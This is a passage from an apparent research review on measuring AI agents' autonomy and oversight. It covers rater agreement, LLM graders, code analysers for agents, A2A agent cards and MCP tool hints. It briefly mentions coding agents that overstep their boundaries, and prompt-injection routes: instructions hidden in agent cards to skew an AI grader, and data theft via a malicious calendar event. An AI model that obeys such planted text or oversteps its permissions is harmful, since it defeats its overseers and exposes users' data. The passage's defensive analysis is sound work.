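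The paper doesn't show how its authors calculated the overall figure, so pooling is a possible explanation. Treating the individual scores as one list of 50 items gives exactly 0.64, which supports this explanation.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) describe the same effect in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*. Five experts rated answers from an AstraZeneca research assistant on four qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for the pooled ratings, but 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three qualities. Granqvist and colleagues advise interpreting agreement one quality at a time. Likewise, a buyer who wants to know whether staff can see what an agent is doing should use the pilot's 0.47 for observability rather than the 0.64.

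### Skewed scores and small samples

The raters agreed equally often on actions and orchestration, but kappa is 0.30 for actions and 0.67 for orchestration because the action scores are skewed. Eight of the ten applications ended up at the higher level for actions, and 25 of the 30 individual scores were "higher". Chance alone would then produce agreement of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and there is so little room above 0.71 that each split among the raters lowers kappa sharply.

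Skew can push kappa much lower than this. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports kappas slightly below zero between an AI judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, and attributes them mainly to skew.

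The raters in the pilot split most often on observability, so the figures don't show that actions were the hardest attribute to score. But the low kappa for actions does point to a weakness. Only two applications, GraphRag_Ollama and AutoTx, ended up at the middle level for actions, and the raters split on both. They mostly agreed on the obvious cases, which made up most of the sample.

With only ten applications, a few scores can also change the result substantially. For both GraphRag_Ollama and AutoTx, two raters saw preset tools and the third saw arbitrary code. If the third rater had agreed with the others, kappa for actions would have risen from 0.30 to 0.82, the highest of the five attributes. A sample this small can show that the method is workable and that some definitions need rewriting, but it can't reliably rank the attributes by rater agreement or predict how well raters would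 agree on other AutoGen applications.

The fifty pooled cases from ten applications aren't independent either, because a confusing codebase affects several scores at once. GraphRag_Ollama and AutoTx account for 7 of the 16 splits. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of configuration files for coding agents, had the same problem with 175 labelled items from 35 repositories. It resampled whole repositories to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a range of 63% to 96% for its classifier's accuracy.

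### What the raters disagreed about

Cihon and colleagues trace the disagreements to three places where the flags don't settle the score:

- **Actions.** A developer can write custom tools or add a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything the application can do. The email assistant might have code execution turned off but include a custom tool that passes text to the server's command line.
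- **Environment.** An application in a container may still reach other systems through their APIs, the interfaces that let programs call outside services. The assistant can't alter the machine it runs on, but it could empty a mailbox held by the mail provider.
- **Observability.** Logs may help a developer find bugs without telling users anything. If the shop's server records every email the assistant sends, but the staff can't open the log, one rater might count the log as oversight and another might not.

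Another possible cause is that one rater may have understood some of the definitions differently, which a practice round might have exposed. That rater disagreed with the other two in 12 of the 16 splits, while the other two agreed with each other on 46 of the 50 scores. Granqvist and colleagues found a similar pattern on their least reliable dimension, whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope. The number of answers that each of their five experts marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30.

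In 48 of the 50 cases, the published consensus score is one that at least two of the three raters had given. One exception is Dream Team's observability, which all three raters put at the middle level but which is listed at the lower level in the results table. On human-in-the-loop, the rule for mixed settings implies the middle level for Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, but no rater gave it to either. All three raters gave Dream Team the same human-in-the-loop score, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters followed the written rules.

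Agreement on the scores also doesn't establish what the levels should measure. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that asks for approval after several searches with one that asks at every mouse click. Three raters could agree perfectly on how often each agent asks and still have no basis for ranking the two by autonomy. The people who write the scale have to decide what the levels measure before anyone starts scoring.

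### Language models as graders

Cihon and colleagues propose AI-assisted grading to score every open-source AutoGen application, because three researchers can't read thousands of repositories. Nobody appears to have published a study in which a language model grades agents' autonomy or oversight from their code or documentation and human raters score the same agents for comparison.

*SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in software vulnerability research, comes closest to testing whether human raters and AI graders agree. *SoK* used Claude models to read published sources and work out when AI systems first reached each level of autonomy in different parts of the field. The models had to quote a source for every value, and a script checked the quotations. In 83% of comparisons, two runs of the same grading agreed on whether a level had been reached.

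The authors then scored the 16 most recent entries themselves and agreed with the models on only 10. After seeing the differences, they wrote down their scoring preferences, including a rule about corroboration, and had the models rescore everything. Agreement on the highest level reached rose to 15 of 16. The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of individual steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83.

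The improvement suggests that much of the original disagreement came from rules the authors had never stated. But they wrote those rules after comparing scores on the same entries, so this isn't an independent test. The models were also grading reports of what AI systems had achieved, and it is easier to find an achievement in a published paper than an approval step in unfamiliar code.

Other work suggests which attributes a language model could grade well. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) compares the instruction files that developers write for coding agents with the code those files describe. Language models were best suited to well-defined tasks with checkable evidence, such as finding an import in a file, and least suited to judging intent. By analogy, a model should easily find `use_docker=False` but may struggle, as human raters did, to decide whether a log gives users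 meaningful oversight.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people audited labels that an AI agent had assigned to records of how developers adapted skills. About 96% of the agent's labels were correct, but it assigned only about 84% of the labels that the auditors thought should be there. A grader that misses things at a similar rate could overlook an assistant's only function for sending email and rate the assistant as less autonomous than it is. It could also overlook an approval step and rate the assistant as more autonomous than it is.

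A model that gives the same scores every time isn't necessarily accurate. Granqvist and colleagues ran each of their AI judges three times, and Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 across runs, far above the 0.54 among the human experts. But a model can misread AutoGen's defaults the same way on every run, so repeated runs can't replace a comparison with scores from people who have read the code.

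### The test that is needed

*One Skill Too Many* studies skills and repositories and doesn't score autonomy, but its method of checking agreement can be reused. Two people labelled random samples without seeing the language model's labels, then resolved their differences by discussion. For repository types, with a sample of 100, alpha was 0.84 between the two people and 0.80 between their consensus and the model. Reporting both figures lets readers compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

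To test agreement on autonomy scores, researchers would need a random sample of AutoGen or AG2 applications, plus extra examples of the rare levels, such as agents that can only hold a conversation. They would have to use a single framework version and specify how to score a missing setting. They should also develop the scoring rules on one set of applications and test them on another, to avoid the problem in *SoK*. The AI grader would get the same files and rules as the human raters, and would have to quote the line of code behind each score.

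In *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents from records of real use, a third person reviews the work and both raters' scores and reasons, then sets a reference grade. The researchers can then measure bias, the average amount by which the AI judge grades above or below the reference. In a test of autonomy grading, bias would show whether the AI judge tends to understate autonomy, which kappa can't show.

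The results should give raw agreement and kappa separately for each attribute, with uncertainty estimated by resampling whole applications. Some definitions need fixing before this comparison would be worth doing. Human raters' agreement on observability was only 0.47, so a model could disagree with a rater simply because the question is unclear. Asking separately whether the application keeps logs and whether its users can see them would give people and models something more definite to look for.

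## What program analysis recovers from an agent's code

Part of the disagreement over the AutoGen scores came from custom tools, which the flags don't cover. To score an application that has them, someone has to trace what each tool does with the text it receives from the model. Program analysis can do this automatically, and in 2026 several research groups built analysers for agents. Most look for security flaws, but they also recover facts needed to measure autonomy.

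### From single settings to data flow

Suppose the email assistant has a tool that runs a program on the server. A developer could write it in three ways:

```python
def tool_a(command):
    run(command)

def tool_b(command):
    command = "sort_inbox"
    run(command)

def tool_c(command):
    if command in {"sort_inbox", "archive"}:
        run(command)
```

`tool_a`, `tool_b` and `tool_c` all contain the line `run(command)`, so a search for that line treats them alike. But `tool_a` runs any program named in the model's text, `tool_b` discards the text and always runs the same program, and `tool_c` runs one of two programs. On the pilot's scale for actions, `tool_a` counts as arbitrary code and the other two count as preset tools.

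Data-flow analysis distinguishes them by tracing values through the program. The analyst specifies sources, where untrusted or sensitive values enter, and sinks, the operations where those values could do harm. The analysis marks each value that comes from a source, copies the mark to anything the program builds from that value, and drops the mark when the program overwrites the value. The mark reaches `run` in both `tool_a` and `tool_c`, but disappears on the first line of `tool_b`. To tell `tool_a` from `tool_c`, the analysis also has to recognise the check in `tool_c`.

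*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, uses a similar trio to motivate an analyser called AgentSecGraph. AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running commands or writing files, in 67 agent repositories. It traced a source to 41% of them and found a possible guard for 13%. The 13% isn't the share of operations that are protected, because a guard it found might not work and it might have missed others. Cui also examined 22 behaviours closely enough to reproduce them, and 20 were guarded. The presence of a sensitive operation in the code is therefore weak evidence of how freely an agent can use it.

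### The model chooses the next step

In most programs, the code determines which function can run after which. In the email assistant, the model chooses each tool, so nothing in the code guarantees that the assistant will search before sending an email, or send one at all.

Frameworks hide other connections. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can hand work to an operations agent, which has an email tool that always requires approval. The source code contains no call from one agent to the other. The developer only lists the operations agent among the research agent's possible handoffs, and the framework carries out the handoff. An analyser that follows only ordinary function calls would miss the route from the research agent to the email tool.

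AgentFlow uses built-in descriptions of five frameworks to turn the declarations in a program's code into a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies. It can't predict whether one agent will hand over work to another, so the graph includes every transfer the program permits. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 agent programs and found 238 cases where untrusted input could influence a powerful tool through a prompt.

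A graph that includes every permitted transfer is suitable for measuring designed autonomy, but not exercised autonomy. For example, an assistant whose model never calls the send tool has the same graph as one that sends mail every hour.

### How ACaM works out what an agent can do

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by listing what each part of an agent can access, change and send out. It derives this list from the tools' code rather than their descriptions, which may leave out some of what the code does.

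The example agent has two tools. `get_news` reads a token for a news service from an environment variable, stores it in a dictionary that both tools share, and uses it to fetch headlines. `sync_prefs` sends the whole dictionary to a preferences service. Each tool looks reasonable by itself, but together they send the news token to a service that doesn't need it. ACaM finds this flow in five stages.

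First, it builds a graph of components and data channels. The components are the control loop, the tools, their helper code and the model. The channels include files, network calls, environment variables and shared memory. Fixed rules give each channel a starting label of public, internal or secret, which a language model may raise but never lower. In the example, the environment variable starts as secret and the shared dictionary as internal.

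Second, ACaM gives every component the same list of 19 core capability properties to fill in. They cover:

- access to data, such as reading secrets or writing files
- reach outside the component, such as making network calls, starting other programs or running generated code
- where secrets can travel, including into a tool's return value or out to an external service
- effects on the model, such as letting untrusted text into the agent's memory

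A language model also proposes extra properties for the particular agent. For the example, it proposes a possible leak through shared memory.

Third, static analysis follows the labels through the code. It examines the components that write to a channel before those that read from it, so it has already raised the dictionary's label to secret when it reaches `sync_prefs`. It tracks each dictionary key separately, because a language preference stored beside the token isn't secret.

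Fourth, ACaM turns these facts into values for the properties. Static analysis sets the values that the component's own code establishes and locks them so the language model can't change them. ACaM uses the language model for questions that depend on meaning. For example, static analysis can detect that a tool behaves differently depending on `user.role` or `user.lang`, but only the first is likely to control a user's privileges. The language model also judges that `get_news` isn't leaking the token when it logs in to the news service. The locks don't cover these judgments, so a wrong one could still affect the result.

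Some answers depend on another component, and ACaM records them as conditions. In the fifth stage, it carries settled values across the graph and checks the conditions again, repeating this until a round changes nothing. The example develops as follows:

| Property | After examining each tool | After carrying values across tools |
|---|---|---|
| `get_news` reads a secret | Yes | Yes |
| `get_news` may itself leak a secret | No | No |
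| `sync_prefs` reads a secret | Only if `get_news` puts one in the dictionary | Yes |
| `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | Only if `get_news` puts one in the dictionary | Yes |
| `get_news` takes part in a leak through shared memory | Only if `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | Yes |

`get_news` puts a secret in the dictionary, which settles the third and fourth rows. The fourth row then settles the fifth. The process has to end because a settled value never changes.

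### Why "unknown" is kept apart from "no"

Every yes-or-no property in ACaM starts as "unknown". It becomes "no" only if the analysis establishes that a component lacks the capability, and stays "unknown" if the analysis can't determine the answer. If ACaM treated the two values alike, a tool it couldn't analyze would look as harmless as one it had analyzed and cleared.

The distinction also matters when ACaM combines answers. If a leak requires two things and one is a "no", the result is "no" regardless of the other. If one is a "yes" and the other is "unknown", the result is "unknown". The AutoGen flags have no "unknown" value, so a limit on replies that the rater can't find counts as no limit.

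Santra and colleagues exclude three classes of code from the analysis:

- code that changes itself after deployment
- compiled or remote components whose source isn't available
- code that defeats analysis through obfuscation, reflection (looking up parts of the program by name while it runs) or construction at run time

The second class matters most for ordinary agents. If the shop connects its email assistant to a payments company's MCP server, an analyst can see the connection but usually can't read the server's code.

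When ACaM lacks information, it sometimes assigns a default label instead of "unknown". If a program builds a file's path at run time, ACaM can't determine which file the program will open, so it labels the contents internal. Santra and colleagues chose this default because labelling every such file secret would produce too many false alarms, but they acknowledge that it can hide a real leak.

### How accurate ACaM is

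Santra and colleagues tested the core properties on 24 agents they had annotated by hand. Ten were real agents from GitHub, and 14 were copies of those agents with one or two hidden leaks added. They measured accuracy with macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of reported answers that are right) with recall (the share of true answers that the tool finds), and macro-averaging gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.

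| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| ACaM | 98.3% |
| ACaM without its language model | 93.4% |
| Language models without static analysis | 81.4% |

The last figure favors the language models, since it uses the best of 12 set-ups for each agent. Most of the accuracy comes from static analysis. Three of the 24 agents account for about 85% of the total improvement from adding a language model. On the other 21, average accuracy rises only from about 98% to 99%.

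The team also tested whether each method could reconstruct the hidden leaks, scoring seven facts about each one, such as where the secret came from and which steps it passed through. ACaM scored 0.98 out of 1, and the better of two language models scored 0.90. The language models usually identified the start and end of a leak but often missed the steps between. Two general-purpose analysers, Pysa and Semgrep, scored 0.34 and 0.27. When the team gave Pysa a crude stand-in for the model, which passed along whatever marks came in, Pysa's score fell to 0.23.

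The 24 agents come from only ten codebases, and the team that built ACaM also wrote the reference answers. Those answers cover only the core properties, so the 98.3% doesn't measure the accuracy of the extra properties that the language model proposed, which led to most of the findings in real agents.

When the team ran ACaM on all 43 unmodified agents in their collection, it reported 123 critical paths, 107 leading to code execution and 16 exposing credentials. The team read all 123 and confirmed that each path exists in the code, and they showed that ten of ACaM's critical and high-severity findings were exploitable. ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, but most of these were checked only by a separate language model.

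Of those 1,800 paths, 1,692 let outside content reach the model and act as an instruction. Because the email assistant reads incoming mail, it would have at least one such path even if a lawyer approved every action. This count reflects how much outside material an agent reads more than how independently it acts.

### Reading configuration files as well as code

ACaM starts from source code, but an agent's reach also depends on its settings. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an analyser that reads both. Its four scanners check Python code, stored credentials, MCP configuration files and system privileges, using 57 rules in total. The MCP rules flag, for example, servers that have access to too much of the file system, lack a sandbox or don't require authentication.

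On a benchmark of 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10 of the flaws, and Bandit, a security scanner for Python, found 11. The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, which is 11 out of 37, but out of all 42 flaws it is 26.2%. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built the benchmark themselves, and 10 of its flaws are in MCP configurations, which Semgrep's rules didn't cover. The comparison shows that scanners need additional rules for agents, but Agent Audit might do less well on flaws someone else chose.

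Agent Audit's data-flow analysis is also much shallower than ACaM's, because it follows values only within a single function. It could distinguish `tool_a` from `tool_b`, but it couldn't follow the news token from one tool to another. In return, it processes about 25,000 lines per second, which is fast enough to run every time a developer changes the code.

Agent Audit's configuration rules come closer to measuring granted autonomy than anything in the AutoGen pilot. If the law firm and the shop each gave an analyst their MCP configuration files, Agent Audit could find differences between their two installations of the same code.

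### Whether a limit covers the path that repeats

The AutoGen flags for orchestration check whether a developer set a limit on replies or rounds. But an agent can have a limit and still run forever. Suppose one agent in the email assistant drafts a reply in at most five messages, and a second agent checks its tone. If the second agent rejects the draft, an outer loop starts the first one again with a new five-message limit, and nothing limits the number of drafts. A rater using the flags would find the five-message limit and give the assistant the middle score.

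Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built an analyser called IAL-Scan. It converts an agent's code and framework declarations into a graph and looks for cycles, which are sets of steps that can lead back to themselves. It selects the cycles that call models or tools, or that keep adding to the agent's stored messages. For each of these, it identifies what determines whether the cycle continues and whether any limit applies to the whole cycle.

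An exit that depends on the model doesn't count as a limit, because the code can't guarantee that it will happen. Many agents, for example, loop until the model stops calling tools, which it usually does. A framework's default limit counts, so an AutoGen 0.2 group chat that relies on the default of ten rounds should pass, although the code flags would score it as unbounded.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories. Static analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model narrowed them to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. AutoGen applications accounted for 22 of the 68. All six false alarms were real cycles with a limit that IAL-Scan had not detected, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework default.

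The confirmed cases affect fewer than 1% of the repositories, but the true share could be higher. The researchers reviewed 239 other places that two language-model baselines had flagged and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They did not search the remaining code by hand. The language-model filter's results also vary between runs and between models. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and three other models kept between 41 and 54. To get the same autonomy score every time, a developer would have to review the 340 candidates directly.

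IAL-Scan checks whether cycles in an agent's code have limits, but it doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone. A cycle with a limit of 5 and one with a limit of 1,000 both pass the check. The analysis does record each limit's value and what it applies to, so a scale for orchestration could use that value.

### What general-purpose analysers miss

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested two standard code analysers on OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, open files and control the browser. They collected 446 published security advisories for which they could recover the flawed code. They used the 229 earlier advisories to write their own rules, called ClawAudit, and kept the 217 later ones for testing.

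| Analyser | Advisories detected with its own rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Using their own rules, the two analysers together detected 31.3% of the advisories. Even this may be too high, because an advisory counted as detected if the analyser flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the low figures to the rules, which were written for web applications and don't cover how an agent builds prompts, loads skills or checks permissions. The full OpenClaw repository was also so large that 21 of CodeQL's 104 queries failed to finish within four hours.

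The added rules find more flaws but also raise many false alarms. On a current version of OpenClaw, each analyser produced more than 3,400 findings with ClawAudit's rules. The researchers checked a sample of 50 and judged 6 correct. These rates may not carry over to the Python agents in the other studies, because OpenClaw is a single program written mainly in a different language. Still, a short list of findings from a general-purpose analyser is weak evidence that an agent can do little.

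Better rules wouldn't catch every flaw, because some depend on what the developer intended. An analyser can't tell from the code alone whether a list of forbidden web addresses is complete, or which user should have access to a file. Similarly, analysis might show that the email assistant asks for approval before sending an email but not before accepting a meeting. Somebody still has to decide whether accepting a meeting should need approval.

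### From capability to autonomy

An agent's capability is what its code can do, and its autonomy depends on how much of that it can do without a person deciding. The law firm's assistant and the shop's have the same capabilities but different autonomy. The number of security flaws is an even worse measure of autonomy than capability is, because an assistant with no flaws could answer mail all night without asking anyone, while a badly written one might ask before every step.

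These analysers can still supply parts of an autonomy score. The table below matches their outputs to the pilot's attributes and combines human approval and observability as oversight. It also includes *Agentproof*, a tool that checks the possible routes through an agent's workflow.

| Analyser | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACaM | Running code, starting programs, writing files, using the network | Files, secrets, databases and services that the code reaches | Which components pass control or data to which | No core property for approval or logging |
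| Agent Audit | Dangerous operations inside tools | File access, sandbox and privilege settings | Some warnings about unlimited repetition | Missing authentication |
| IAL-Scan | Model and tool calls that can repeat | Not a target | Whether a limit covers each cycle | Not a target |
| AgentFlow | Tools available to each agent | Outside servers that supply tools | Handoffs between agents | Approval rules and other checks attached to a tool |
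| ClawAudit | Running commands, loading skills | Limits on file and network access | Not a target | Checks on who may use a function |
| Agentproof | Tools that someone has listed as sensitive | Not a target | Possible routes through the workflow | Whether a route avoids every human step |

The oversight column contains the least information. None of ACaM's 19 core properties records whether a person approves an action, whether a loop has a limit or whether the agent keeps logs. ACaM could show that the email assistant can send mail, but not whether anyone has to approve it first.

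To measure autonomy and not just capability, an analyser would have to connect each consequential action to the human decisions that come before it. *Agentproof* (2026) provides a starting point. Its basic check tests whether the workflow includes a human step anywhere. A stricter version takes a list of sensitive tools, removes every human step from the graph, and checks which of those tools the agent can still reach from the start. If it can reach the send tool, the assistant has a way to send mail without asking anyone.

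The nested email assistant would pass this check, because every route to the send tool goes through the lawyer, even though she approves the task without seeing the email. Data-flow analysis could catch this by testing whether the text that reaches the send tool is the text the person approved. If a model writes or changes the email after the approval, the approval covers only the task. The earlier AutoGen pair would pass both tests, because `runner` shows a person each script and then executes that same script.

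A single approval might also cover many actions. The analyser could remove the human steps and look for cycles that include the send tool. If it finds one, the assistant can send repeatedly between human decisions, and the kind of limit that IAL-Scan looks for would show how many times.

ACaM labels a condition "unknown" if its analysis can't resolve it, as when the condition depends on a customer's approval setting. For conditions that depend on settings, an autonomy measure should instead report the condition itself, such as "sends without approval if the customer turns approval off". This describes the designed autonomy exactly and shows the customer which setting determines the granted autonomy.

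People would still have to choose which actions are consequential, and check that each approval step waits for a person and doesn't return "yes" automatically. The result would be a profile for each action, which researchers could compare with human raters' answers to the same questions. For a version of the email assistant that drafts at most five replies per run, sends each one separately and accepts outside tools, it might look like this:

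| Action | Possible without approval? | Most actions between human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Yes | No limit found |
| Draft a reply | Yes | 5 |
| Send an email | Only if the customer turns approval off | 1 with approval on, 5 with it off |
| Use a tool from a connected MCP server | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row would stay unknown until someone had the customer's list of servers and the code behind them.

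## What agent cards and tool descriptions declare

An analyst who can't get the code behind a connected server can still read the tool descriptions its owner publishes and, if the server is itself an agent, its agent card. These texts are short and easy to collect in bulk. But the owner writes them, and neither of the two main protocols checks them against the code.

An agent card in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents, is a machine-readable file in which a provider describes its agent's skills to other agents. The term also refers to an agent index entry that outside researchers write to document a product.

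### The fields of an A2A card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. An A2A card therefore describes what another agent needs to know to send a request and leaves out most of what happens afterwards.

Suppose a company offers a purchasing agent that other companies' agents can ask to buy office supplies. The table shows an example card for this agent, using the version 1.0 fields in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for the protocol.

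| Field | The purchasing agent's entry | Bearing on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Office Buyer; "Finds, compares and orders office supplies" | Suggests what the agent can do |
| `provider`, `version` | Example Procurement Ltd; 2.1.0 | None directly |
| `supportedInterfaces` | One network address | None |
| `capabilities` | Push notifications and an extended card | Suggests long tasks that continue while the client is disconnected |
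| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | OAuth login with the scope `orders.create` | Limits who can give the agent work |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Plain text; JSON | None |
| `skills` | `compare_prices`; `place_order`, with the example "Reorder paper whenever we run low" | The main evidence of its actions |
| `signatures` | One signature | None |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | Links to a manual and a logo | The manual may describe approvals |

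The skills field is the most informative, but it doesn't list everything the agent can do. Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare (2026) also points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the protocol doesn't standardise what a skill means. One provider could use `place_order` for an agent that fills a basket and leaves the payment to a person, and another could use it for an agent that pays.

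The card's security fields describe the permissions a caller needs, not the agent's own permissions. A client needs the scope `orders.create` to use the purchasing agent. The card has no entry for the credentials the agent uses to pay suppliers, or for what else those credentials allow.

A public card can also be incomplete by design, because a provider can list additional skills in an extended card that clients must log in to retrieve. A researcher who collected only public cards would miss those skills.

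The standard fields don't cover approval rules, limits on actions or containment. The company Storyteq, which publishes A2A cards for its agents, tells readers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection. It controls tool access through a separate key. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a shorter form of the card with only a name, description, interfaces, version and skills.

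A provider can add information to an agent card through an extension, which has an identifier, a description and its own parameters. The purchasing company could define one for spending limits and require every client to comply with it. Clients from other companies would first have to learn its format. A researcher comparing cards would find spending limits only where providers had chosen to declare them.

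### What the purchasing agent's card leaves open

Someone assessing the purchasing agent's autonomy would still have to ask:

- Does a person approve every order, only orders above a certain amount, or none?
- How much can the agent spend on one order or in one month, and who can change the limit?
- Which supplier accounts and payment methods can it use?
- Can it place an order without a new request, as the paper example suggests?
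- How many steps can it take before it has to stop or ask someone?
- Can it pass work to other agents, and do the same limits apply to them?
- Which files and networks can it reach from the machine it runs on?
- Can the customer see a log of its actions, and reverse an order?

A provider can publish the same A2A card for a customer that requires approval for every order and one that requires none. The card can therefore describe part of an agent's designed autonomy, but it doesn't establish the agent's granted autonomy.

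Under the A2A protocol, a client can ask any agent to cancel a task, but the agent may not support cancellation at that stage or may already have finished. Spending rules may be set outside A2A. Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal are building payment authorization as a separate layer alongside the protocol.

A2A provides for human approval only while a task is running. If the purchasing agent needs permission to spend, it can switch the task to a state called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. The client can then reject the request, negotiate, or get authorization from a person, an agent or another service. If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent. Switching to this state doesn't grant permission, and the purchasing agent can't assume that a credential it receives for one step covers later messages.

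The card has no field for whether an agent ever uses this state, so an evaluator has to read the code or watch a task run. Even a recorded request doesn't prove that a person was involved, because the client could be another agent with the authority to approve purchases itself. In that case, counting these requests would overstate human oversight.

### What a signature on a card proves

A provider can sign its card, although the protocol doesn't require it. The provider removes the `signatures` field, puts the remaining content into a standard form so that the same content always produces the same text, and signs that text with a private key. The client repeats the first two steps and uses the matching public key to check the signature against the result. The check fails if anyone has changed the agent's address or skills since the provider signed the card. AG2 notes that the signature stays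 with the card, so the check still works after a client has stored the card or a registry has passed it on.

Verifying a card's signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this exact content, but not who that is. The signature can include an address for fetching the public key, so an impostor could sign a false card and direct clients to the impostor's own key. Ghumare advises verifying the signature first, then deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

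A trusted signature doesn't make the content true either. The purchasing company could claim in a signed card that a person checks every order when nobody does. The signature would still have some value in a dispute, because the company couldn't easily deny publishing the claim.

Reading cards automatically is also risky, because a client usually passes the card's text to a language model, and an attacker can hide instructions in the descriptions or examples. Ghumare therefore recommends treating cards as untrusted input. An AI grader that scored autonomy from cards would have the same problem, since a provider could include instructions to give a low score.

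### The four MCP hints

MCP describes individual tools. Each tool has a name, a list of the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads when choosing which tool to call. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a March 2025 revision also let developers attach a display title and four yes-or-no hints, called annotations.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a client might do |
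|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, and not just additions | True | Warn the user if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

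The first two hints give some information about a tool's impact, and a client can use them to decide when to ask for approval. They don't record whether the client actually asks, so the send tool would have the same hints in the law firm's assistant and the shop's.

Even accurate hints can mislead raters about a tool's impact. Placing an order adds a record to a supplier's system and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false for a tool that spends a customer's money. The same applies to a tool that sends email. A rater who treated every non-destructive tool as low impact would therefore underrate two of the most consequential actions these agents take.

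Missing hints cause the opposite error, making tools look riskier than they are. Each missing hint defaults to the riskier value, which is sensible for a client deciding whether to run an unfamiliar tool. But many servers have no annotations, and a measure that applied the defaults would count even their price-lookup tools as potentially destructive. A static measure should record a missing hint as missing. Otherwise its scores will partly reflect how carefully developers fill in their documentation.

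The hints can be false, since a developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. According to the maintainers' summary of the specification, clients "must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server". The documentation for Model Context Protocol's C# software kit has a blunter warning: "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers."

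During the original review of MCP's tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including titles. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat a user's decision to install a server as enough evidence to trust it.

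Even if the hints were trustworthy, each would describe only one tool. The developer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, like the mailbox assistant in OWASP's example. The mailbox assistant's search tool is read-only, but it becomes dangerous alongside a tool that can send what it finds. Researchers demonstrated data theft through such a combination, using a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. Assessing the combination requires a list of every tool connected in the same session, and users often connect several servers at once.

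### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how far tool descriptions can be trusted. They treat a tool as a pair: the description that the model sees, including the tool's name and inputs, and the code that runs. The pair is inconsistent if

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is what the tool does and Ψ is its side effects. The definition compares each as the description presents it with what the code produces. A description is a mismatch if it claims too much or too little about the tool's function, or if it omits a side effect.

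The servers came from a dataset that other researchers had gathered from several large MCP marketplaces. Shi and colleagues kept the 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language, which accounts for nearly 40% of working MCP servers. These servers had 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description, leaving 17,030 to check. One likely reason for the missing descriptions is that the Python kit can take a tool's description from a comment in its code, so a developer who leaves out the comment publishes a tool without one.

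Their detector, DCIChecker, first collects the code that belongs to each tool, following calls to other functions in the same project up to three layers deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file changes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this code with the tool's description. One prompt asks the model whether the two are consistent, and another asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even about the type of inconsistency, a third prompt has the model weigh the two explanations and decide.

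The team checked 400 real tools by hand, 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Two authors judged each one independently, and a third researcher settled disagreements.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only whether the pair is consistent | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Asking only whether the pair is inconsistent | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both questions, with a third prompt to settle conflicts | 96.0% | 97.5% |

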